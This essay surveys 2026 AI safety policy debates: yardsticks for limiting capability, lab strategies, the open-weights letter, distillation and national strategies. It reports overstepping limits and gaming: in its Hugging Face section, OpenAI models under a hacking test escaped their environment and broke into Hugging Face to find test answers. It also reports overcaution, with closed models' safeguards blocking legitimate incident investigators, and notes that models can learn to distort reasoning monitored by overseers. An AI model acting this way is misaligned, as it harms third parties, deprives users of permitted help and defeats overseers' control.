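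For a text of N tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th correct token. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. The losses in the example are about 1.39 and 0.92.

OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training, so a model cannot do well by memorising it. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems when it fell to about 0.76. If these are ordinary per-token figures, the typical probability of a correct token rose from 37% to 47%, which looks modest for such a large difference in ability. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), MIRI co-founder Eliezer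 Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Developers could therefore agree to stop at a particular loss without knowing which abilities that would rule out.

Perplexity is a suitable metric for OpenAI's concern about monitoring because it measures pretraining. If stronger pretraining lets models solve more problems without written reasoning, perplexity tracks the part of their ability that a monitor reading the chain of thought would miss.

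It does not cover the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as writing code. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's own loss curve with it. His comparison of four OpenAI models, reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), shows how much the measure can miss. The last column is Anthropic's index of overall capability, where higher is better.

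| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but is much less capable than o1 and o3, because OpenAI trained those two to reason. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit based on loss alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. Such a limit would be more informative now, because pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

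Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Pachocki's September essay supports this point by describing how a model with generally aligned thoughts can learn to distort them when developers train it hard enough on very difficult objectives. However, Pachocki does not propose using perplexity alone, and a limit that combined it with other measurements could reduce the problem.

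Comparing companies is harder still. Each measures loss on its own code, and some code is easier to predict. Models also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, while another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.25. Both have a total loss of 250, so they predict the passage equally well, but the first appears better per token. Evaluators could solve this particular problem by testing every model on the same secret text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

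### Measuring capability or computing power instead

Anthropic's index adapts the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short technical guide, explains that the Epoch index uses item response theory, a statistical method also used in many school exams. The method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so success on a hard benchmark counts for more than success on an easy one. Developers can then compare models that were not tested on all the same benchmarks.

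The index counts everything a model can do in the tests, however it learned to do it. Its weakness is that people must keep writing harder tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Another problem, which Lewis (2026) describes in *General capability*, is that no available measure of AI ability has equal-sized units like those on a thermometer. A rise from 127 to 137 on Anthropic's index need not be the same improvement as a rise from 137 to 147. Regulators could still use such an index to rank models but should be wary of using it to limit how fast AI improves.

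Anthropic also plans to combine several measures rather than rely on one number. According to oaoage, these will cover overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also published figures on how it allocates its computing power. The measure of research speed will be especially hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is both commercial and safety-related, as with the hidden limit in Claude Fable 5.

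Governments have usually preferred to base limits on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Officials can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, without access to the model. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 200 billion parameters and 8 trillion training tokens needs about 10²⁵ operations. A compute limit can also include reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure.

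But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, therefore considers perplexity a better guide than compute. Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, so a threshold at that level would not have covered them.

### Which developers each yardstick would stop first

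A yardstick can favour a company even when everyone has to obey the same number, because developers reach high capability by different routes.

| Yardstick | Developer it would constrain first | What outsiders cannot see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining loss | The one with the strongest pretrained model, even if its finished product is not the best | How companies' losses compare on the same text |
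| Capability index | The one with the most capable finished model | Results on private tests, and how unreleased models score |
| Training compute | The one with the largest training runs | The exact compute behind most closed models |
| AI's contribution to AI research | The one that has automated the most research | Most of the detailed evidence |

Anthropic's preferred index would probably restrain Anthropic early, given Claude Fable 5.2's strong results, so the proposal does not match the company's position. However, Anthropic could considerably influence the result if it also chose the tests. A compute limit would suit Anthropic better if its models need less computation than competitors' models. It would suit Google poorly, because Google has the chips for very large training runs.

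OpenAI's loss has fallen sharply, and its next internal model is better still. If its pretrained models lead the industry, a perplexity limit would stop OpenAI first. If Anthropic or Google has stronger pretrained models, the limit would hold back OpenAI's competitors while OpenAI continued to improve through reinforcement learning. Outsiders cannot tell which company leads, because the published curves show only how fast each company is improving. Even that comparison is uncertain. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little test data.

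There is no good evidence that OpenAI chose perplexity to handicap its rivals. The choice will be easier to judge when OpenAI names the first limit, since a limit well above its next model's ability would not restrict the company.

### Google DeepMind's research programme

Google DeepMind set out its strategy most fully in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Rohin Shah and colleagues published in April 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper divides severe risks into misuse by people, misalignment, honest mistakes, and structural risks that arise when many people and systems interact and no single one is at fault. It concentrates on the first two because developers can do the most about them by technical means.

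To prevent misuse, Google DeepMind would test models for dangerous abilities, then restrict access to those abilities, watch for abuse and protect the weights from theft. Its first defence against misalignment is to train the model well, which becomes difficult once people can no longer judge the model's work unaided. Shah and colleagues propose "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge that work. For example, two copies of a model might debate an answer, each pointing out the other's errors. The second defence, in case the training has failed, is to treat the model like an employee who might be a spy, giving it few permissions and monitoring what it does.

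The plan assumes that capability will rise fairly smoothly as computing power and research effort increase. Developers could then test their methods on each generation of models before the next made failure much more dangerous. A sudden jump in capability would undermine this approach. The paper describes the plan as a research agenda with many unsolved problems. It largely leaves governance aside, though it warns that competition could cause a race to the bottom on safety.

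Such a programme suits Google, which has one of the world's largest AI research staffs and designs its own chips. Amplified oversight and constant monitoring require a lot of extra computation, which is easier to afford with in-house hardware. The strategy also sets no new limit on how fast Google may proceed. In 2025, its *Frontier Safety Framework* described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would make society safer only if other developers adopted similar ones. That is often true, but it also gives each developer a reason to wait for the rest.

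Google's other revenue affects how much it loses by being cautious. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google already had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but kept it from general release. Each company's view of early release suited its business at the time, since Google had a profitable search engine and a reputation to protect, while OpenAI had much less to lose and could gain a new market.

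Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told Bloomberg in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. He has long hoped that scientists would complete the last steps to AGI through an international collaboration similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Google could support itself through advertising and cloud computing during a pause, but OpenAI and Anthropic could not, so a pause would be a smaller sacrifice for Google than for them. The plan to prevent misuse conflicts more clearly with what Google does. It relies on restricting and monitoring access, which open weights rule out, yet Google releases open-weight models and signed the July letter.

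### xAI, Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 on the theory that an AI whose main goal was to understand the universe would preserve humanity, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. He also argues that training a model to say comforting falsehoods is dangerous. The second argument is stronger, because honest models are easier to supervise. Curiosity does not imply kindness, since scientists harm laboratory animals in order to learn from them. Truth-seeking matches xAI's position because it lets the company present its chatbot Grok's tendency to refuse less than competitors as a safety principle, and because xAI has ready access to posts on Musk's social network X. Those posts have also been a safety liability. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler on X, and xAI blamed an update that had made it echo extremist posts. Musk's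 support in 2024 for SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on large developers, did not match xAI's position, since xAI would have had to obey it.

Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman wants to trade some capability for control. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay from November 2025, he rejects the goal of unlimited, highly autonomous AI and proposes systems that serve people within set limits, such as one with expert-level skill in medical diagnosis. A narrow system has fewer ways to cause harm, and people can check its work against a known standard. Specialised assistants also suit Microsoft's business, since it already sells software to hospitals and offices. Microsoft had less to give up than its competitors, because its contract with OpenAI had prevented it from pursuing AGI independently until October 2025. Suleyman has said that Microsoft would stop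 developing a system that might escape its control. That promise could cost the company sales if customers came to prefer more autonomous AI, though it would still profit from such AI through its large stake in OpenAI.

Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, began with the opposite of iterative deployment. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, planned to build a safe superintelligence as the company's first and only product, so that commercial pressure would not rush the work. This suited a small group of eminent researchers with investors but no customers, who could use nearly all their computing power for research. In November 2025, however, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had come to see more value in releasing AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI until they see it. Gradual release would expose his company to some of the commercial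 pressure it was set up to avoid. His change of view also lends some support to OpenAI's original argument, since he had no consumer product to defend.

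## The safety case for open weights and who gains from it

Twenty-five companies and organisations were the first to sign *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the open letter of 24 July. As Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, American officials were then debating whether to restrict Chinese models such as Kimi K3, which Beijing-based Moonshot AI had released eight days earlier. The signatories responded with arguments about safety as well as competition and American leadership.

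### How openness could make AI safer

Attackers will use advanced AI whatever the rules are, so the signatories of Microsoft's letter want defenders to have models of comparable ability. A security team could then look for weaknesses in its own systems, simulate attacks and respond to real ones. With an open-weight model, it could do this on its own machines, without sending confidential data to an AI company or asking for permission.

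The signatories also expect many independent researchers to find more flaws than one company's staff would. They compare open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. The comparison is imperfect because a programmer can read source code and see what each line does, whereas nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights that way. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* points out that developers seldom publish the training data and code that would help explain the weights. Outsiders can still test an open-weight model more freely than a closed one, because they can retrain it, examine its internal workings and keep using the same version for years.

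Fixing the flaws that researchers find is harder. People who run ordinary software usually want security updates, because the flaws endanger them. But the person exploiting a failure in a model's safeguards is often the one running the model, and will keep the old copy. Published research can improve the next model but can't repair the copies that attackers already have.

The third argument is about concentration. If a few closed models do most of the world's important work, a breach or bad decision at one provider can affect everybody. The signatories call such providers "single points of failure". Use of open models could become concentrated too. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt suggests that one of them might become standard infrastructure, as the Linux operating system did. A hidden flaw in that model would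 spread to every product built on it, although each operator could replace or modify its own copy.

The signatories acknowledge that developers lose control of released weights. They propose rigorous testing and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when people can repair the damage and tighten the rules afterwards. It is a poor standard for pandemics, because the first one could kill a very large number of people.

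### Anthropic's reply

In Anthropic's 27 July statement, Amodei agreed with much of the letter. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and accepted that they widen access, strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control.

His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This fear has little to do with openness, since the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services. He therefore wants chip controls and action against industrial-scale distillation, both of which would slow Chinese developers whether or not they publish their weights.

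Amodei's second concern is misuse and poor alignment, and here he does think open weights may add to the risk. He wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones such as those from start-ups and universities. He says the tests would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might agree to them because it would also suffer from a biological attack.

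Even if every developer had to pass the same test, open-weight developers would find it harder. A closed model that is good at helping attackers might still pass if its developer controlled who used it and how, but an open-weight developer would have to show that its model was safe even after users removed the filters. This extra burden reflects a real difference in risk, so it isn't a reason to reject testing, but it means Anthropic could comply more easily than Moonshot or Mistral. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies", which might narrow this gap by making open-weight models safer.

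Masnick's full title accuses Anthropic of wanting to "Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". The charge fits chip controls and action on distillation fairly well, because both would weaken the leading open-weight models, which are Chinese, without restricting Anthropic's products. It fits mandatory testing less well, because Anthropic's models would have to pass too.

### Whether access helps attackers or defenders more

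The main factual disagreement between Amodei and the signatories is whether broad access favours defenders, and the answer probably differs by field.

Several features of cybersecurity help defenders. A software maker can find flaws with the same search an attacker would use, and then repair them. The maker also has the source code and can search before releasing the product. It can then send one repair to millions of customers at almost no cost. Defenders are weakest where nobody installs repairs, as with old hospital equipment or factory controllers whose manufacturers have closed.

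In biology, knowing about a danger does much less to remove it. To counter the weaponised virus that Amodei fears, defenders would have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine, then persuade people to take it. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, as evidence that this takes years even when it goes well. The size of the danger is uncertain because attackers would still need laboratory skills that a model may not be able to teach, but the difference in speed is hard to dispute.

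The same release policy could be safe for one kind of knowledge and dangerous for another, depending on how quickly defenders can act. Suppose a developer gives its best model only to trusted defenders at first, and an equally capable open-weight model appears L months later. If defenders need D months to act on what the first model reveals, attackers have an advantage for D − L months, or none if D is smaller than L. With a hypothetical lead of six months, a software repair that takes two months arrives in time, but a vaccination programme that takes 24 months leaves people exposed for 18 months.

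The letter's signatories want defenders everywhere to have models comparable to those of attackers. But as open-weight models get closer to the best closed ones, L shrinks and defenders with early access lose their head start. Wide release helps the many organisations that would never have received early access, but somewhat disadvantages those that would have.

In July 2026 closed models still had a considerable head start in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of the previous month. K3 finished the whole attack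 in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it six and seven times. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting known flaws in a browser component, K3 never gained full control of the target, but the leading models did so on about 20.

To measure the closed models' full ability, the testers had switched off the safeguards that are active in the public versions. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. In July, a criminal could therefore choose between stronger models that would often refuse and a weaker one that would not. The Decoder quotes a warning that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

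Amodei wants pre-release testing to settle such questions. Testing can measure how much a model helps one attacker, but whether society ends up safer also depends on how many defenders adopt the same model and how quickly they fix the flaws it finds. The simulated network had no active defenders, so that test could not measure either factor.

### What the Hugging Face incident shows

Both sides could also cite the July attack on Hugging Face, which Amodei later gave as a reason for slowing down. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports that staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own machines.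 They finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending the stolen passwords and other sensitive data in the log outside the company.

When Hugging Face wrote this, it did not know which model had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards deliberately reduced. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

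Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, which announced a coalition for open security tools, presented the incident as proof that defenders need open frontier models and asked policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The incident supports part of this argument. Safeguards on closed models can obstruct defenders in an emergency, and defenders can avoid this by running an open model on their own machines. The incident also shows that keeping weights closed does not prevent serious accidents, since restrictions on releasing models would not have affected a test inside OpenAI.

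The case for frontier open models is weaker. GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed models on government tests of attacking ability, but it was good enough to analyse the log. Defenders may therefore need a capable open model, but not one that matches the best attacker. Closed providers can also reduce the problem by approving defenders in advance. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cybersecurity. Under such a programme, though, the provider still decides who qualifies, and defenders would still have to send it sensitive data.

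Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson than Nvidia, even though hosting open models is its business. It advised companies to have a suitable model ready on their own machines and added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". One incident can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights overall, because nobody knows how many attackers use them without being caught.

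### Who signed, and when

Tom's Hardware described the letter's first signatories as mainly chip and server makers, cloud operators, business software and security firms, and investors (*Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, 2026). The model developers among them, including Meta and Mistral, had all published weights before. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent. Willison credits Microsoft with organising the letter, while Masnick credits Nvidia.

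The list grew quickly. TechRadar reported that OpenAI had signed but Google had not, and both were on the list by the following Monday, according to Axios's *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Amazon and SpaceX, whose AI arm makes Grok, also joined, but Anthropic did not.

| Company | Relevant sources of income | Response to the letter |
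| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Chips for any model | Signed on the first day |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing, software, access to closed and open models | Signed on the first day |
| Meta | Advertising | Signed on the first day |
| OpenAI | Mainly access to closed models | Signed within days |
| Google | Advertising, cloud computing, access to closed models | Signed within days |
| Amazon | Cloud computing, online retail | Signed later |
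| Anthropic | Access to closed models | Did not sign |

Microsoft sells closed models through its Azure cloud service and hosts open ones beside them, as The State of AI noted, so Tom's Hardware was not quite right, even on the first day, to say that no signatory sold access to a closed frontier model. Meta had helped to popularise open-weight models, but Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* treats an open release of Meta's strong Muse Spark 1.2 model as a hypothetical move that would badly hurt Anthropic and OpenAI. Whether Muse Spark counts as a frontier model depends on the definition, but either way Meta could defend openness in general while keeping one of its best models closed.

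How much a company depends on closed models explains who was absent on the first day better than whether it has a closed model. Microsoft can earn money from whichever model its customers choose, and Meta's advertising business would survive if models became free. The three absent companies had more to lose, although Google had much less to lose than the other two. Axios similarly concluded that the industry was dividing "along economic lines".

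OpenAI's signature does not fit that pattern. The company signed within days of 22 July, when Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism", as quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

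OpenAI's reversal was smaller than the headlines suggested, and its signature is weak evidence that it had changed its mind about the risks. OpenAI already had an open-weight model, and its spokesperson had told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". Altman said he was "glad to see" the letter before his company signed it, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. Signing also committed OpenAI to little, because the signatories ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" but do not have to release a model themselves. Refusing had become harder, since Masnick reports that attention had quickly turned to the absence of the three leading developers.

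### Why chip and cloud suppliers want cheap models

Two products are complements when people use them together, such as printers and ink. When printers become cheaper, people buy more of them and need more ink, so a company that sells ink can gain by helping to make printers cheap and interchangeable. Economists call this commoditising a complement. Models and computing power are also complements, because nobody can run a model without chips.

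Suppose a closed model does a job for $10, of which $4 pays for computing and $6 goes to the model's developer. A customer with $1,000 buys 100 jobs, including $400 of computing. If a free open-weight model does the job equally well, the price can fall to $4. The same budget then buys 250 jobs, and all $1,000 goes to computing. The chip and cloud suppliers take in $600 more without improving their products. They would gain nothing if the customer still wanted only 100 jobs, so the strategy depends on demand growing as the price falls.

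Nvidia also benefits because open weights create buyers that run models on their own machines. Google and Amazon design some of their own AI chips, but most of these buyers have no such alternative, as Tom's Hardware points out. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said early in 2026 that open models already produced a quarter of all AI output, measured in tokens.

Nvidia pays for this strategy. Interconnects cites reports that the company is spending $26 billion on its open model programme, which includes publishing training code and as much data as it legally can. Nvidia wants many organisations to build models and buy the chips to run them. Interconnects warns that open-source AI will depend increasingly on Nvidia's money, and that the investment must pay for itself within a few years. If Nvidia stopped paying, the variety of developers that the letter presents as a protection could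 shrink.

Nvidia's interest in open models has a limit, because the leading closed developers also buy enormous numbers of its chips. Those developers would have less to spend on training if free models destroyed their profits. Huang's stated view that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models" fits a company that sells chips to the developers of both.

Chip makers would therefore have reason to support open weights even if these had no net effect on safety, so their support adds little evidence for their arguments.

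### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

Moonshot had an immediate commercial reason for openness because it could not serve all its customers. It stopped taking new subscriptions three days after presenting K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing weights lets a company use computing power that others have already built. Cloud companies around the world can run the model, which spreads Moonshot's influence, and Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access. American export controls make this approach more attractive. However, *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported that the weights came with a restrictive licence.

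Liang Wenfeng, the founder of Hangzhou-based DeepSeek, told investors that the company would probably keep its most advanced models open and that openness and revenue were compatible, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. DeepSeek earns nothing when a company runs its models itself, but ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that business customers are its largest source of revenue, presumably because many prefer to pay DeepSeek to run the models for them. Liang expects China to drive down the price of AI as it did with manufactured goods.

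According to ChinaTalk, the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting. Investors mostly ask about money, so this is weak evidence of Liang's private views. But the reasons he gave for openness were about business and technical progress, and they would hold even if openness did nothing for safety.

Moonshot's safety argument is that open-weight models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). This addresses a real weakness for defenders, because software makers have little reason to search for flaws in products they no longer sell. However, an organisation still needs someone to repair the flaws a model finds.

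### The distillation dispute

American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Alibaba, of gaining much of their ability by distilling American models without permission. The letter's signatories defend distillation as a common technique and want narrow rules against unlawful extraction. Amodei also favours targeted rules but is more worried about distillation than they are, because it weakens chip controls.

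Distillation is easy to find in Chinese research. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba's own researchers used OpenAI models to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. These published projects are far smaller than the campaigns American companies describe. Anthropic told a Senate committee in June that Alibaba had carried out the largest distillation attack it knew of.

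An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

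The accusation about K3 is particularly hard to judge. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5. Masnick replied that several people he spoke to could not see how, since Anthropic had released Fable 5 only five weeks before K3 came out and had taken it offline for part of that time. A developer can distil late in training, so the short gap makes the claim less likely but doesn't rule it out. The Decoder suggested that distillation could explain why K3 was strong in general but weak at hacking, because Anthropic's filters block answers about advanced cyberattacks. But K3 would show the same pattern if Moonshot had put little effort into hacking.

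If the accusations are right, they also weaken the claim that closed weights contain capabilities. Military researchers in China trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models, without needing the weights, according to a separate Reuters review in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). This supports acting on distillation, as Amodei wants to, and his point that banning open weights would do nothing about his main fear.

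Each side's arguments here closely match its commercial interests. Stopping distillation would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from cheaper competitors, and both already restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. Open-weight developers would lose a cheap source of training data. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could also restrict independently built models, because a developer may struggle to prove that none of its training data came from someone else's AI.

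### What Moonshot removed from its next model

In October Moonshot accepted a measurable loss of capability for a safety reason. Before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger version of K3, it removed cyberattack material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks. It said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot compared the released model with a similar version trained without these cuts. On its in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reports that K3 had solved 33.3%. Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Much of the skill needed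 to attack software appears to come from learning to write software well, so a developer that wants an open-weight model to be excellent at programming may have to accept that it will also be fairly good at hacking.

Removing training data has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because a user cannot recover missing knowledge just by stripping out the refusals. Someone with suitable data could still train the model further and restore some of what Moonshot removed.

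Because of the measure, Moonshot lost the highest score among open-weight models on its own test to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7%. The commercial loss was probably modest, because far more customers pay for coding than for hacking. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot also had political reasons to be careful. The White House had accused it of using banned chips, and a week before the release China had proposed export controls on AI tools for creating malware.

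Moonshot's standard allows risk to keep increasing, because a model that stays behind the most capable hacker can still be much more dangerous than the model it replaces, as K3.1 Pro was. If every open-weight developer promises only to avoid setting a new record, the models anyone can download will keep improving as fast as the leading closed models.

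## How governments' safety strategies fit their national strengths

American export controls limit the chips that Moonshot can use, and Chinese law governs what it may publish. The United States and China also have national AI safety strategies, as do the European Union and the United Kingdom. All four say they want AI that people can trust, but each prefers methods that build on its existing strengths.

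| Government | Safe outcome it describes | Means it prefers | Strength this rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | The world relies on American AI, and adversaries can't steal or misuse it | Fast private development, exports to allies, chip controls | Leading companies, chips and data centres |
| China | AI stays under human control and every country shares the benefits | Open models, wide use in industry, rules made by many countries together | Popular open models, a huge economy in which to use them |
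| European Union | Trustworthy AI that respects safety and fundamental rights | Binding law for everyone who sells in Europe | A market of about 450 million people |
| United Kingdom | People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in | International standards and independent testing | A respected state testing institute |

### The United States

*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House's official strategy, describes AI as a race for "global dominance". It argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economic and military power. It therefore proposes removing rules that slow companies down, building data centres faster, and selling American chips, models and software to allies as a package. The title of a commentary from the British think tank Chatham House, *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), sums up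 one foreign criticism.

The safety case for leading in AI is that dangers appear first in the strongest models. The White House expects the risks in American models to indicate what adversaries will soon have. Government testers can work with developers to look for those risks early, so the country can prepare its defences.

Chip controls depend most directly on American strength, because the United States and its allies hold near-monopolies on many parts of the chipmaking process. The White House wants to extend the controls to components of chipmaking machines, use location checks in the chips to catch smuggling, and threaten tariffs against allies that sell China what American companies are not allowed to sell it. It wants these measures because computing power makes new military capabilities possible.

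The government has not applied these controls consistently. In April 2025 it blocked Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed for that market. By August it had agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 for a 25% share. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That may be good commercial strategy, but it contradicts the safety reason for the controls, because the chips are just as useful to a foreign army when the government takes a share of the revenue. In November 2026 the government tightened the rules again by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

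American policy on open models depends on which country develops them. In the plan, the White House said open weights had "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers worldwide might build on them, and it wanted those models to be American. Some members of the administration already worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared, according to Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025). By October 2026, Chinese developers had become the global default for open-weight AI, as Gupta, Fuller and Speer write in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. By then, Kratsios had accused Moonshot of copying an American model, and officials had discussed restricting Chinese models.

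National interest explains both positions, because a widely used model gives influence to the country that made it. There is also a safety reason that would hold even if the United States had no AI industry. The Manhattan Institute brief cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier to hijack or jailbreak than American ones.

American policy has sometimes worked against the plan. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the government barred everyone except US nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and security experts in allied countries. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone a day later, and the Commerce Department lifted the ban within three weeks. The government had stopped an American company from selling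 its best products less than a year after the White House called for exporting American AI to allies. Fear of the models' hacking ability explains the ban better than a wish to reward American industry.

Trump's statements shifted during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) reported that on 24 September, the day he received the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Yet the two men agreed to create a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In early November Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China.

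The presidents met again that month in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump still warned there that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). He had accepted some limits that would also bind China, but he still opposed regulation in general. Shared limits suit the leading country because they help it stay ahead. The US lead can't explain why Trump changed his tone, though, because the United States was also ahead in September.

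### China

Chinese President Xi Jinping presented China's position at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he asked how people could get along with thinking machines and stay secure once algorithms take part in decisions. He wants AI to be "secure and controllable", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). He also wants the United Nations to play an important role and poorer countries to get help, and he announced a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

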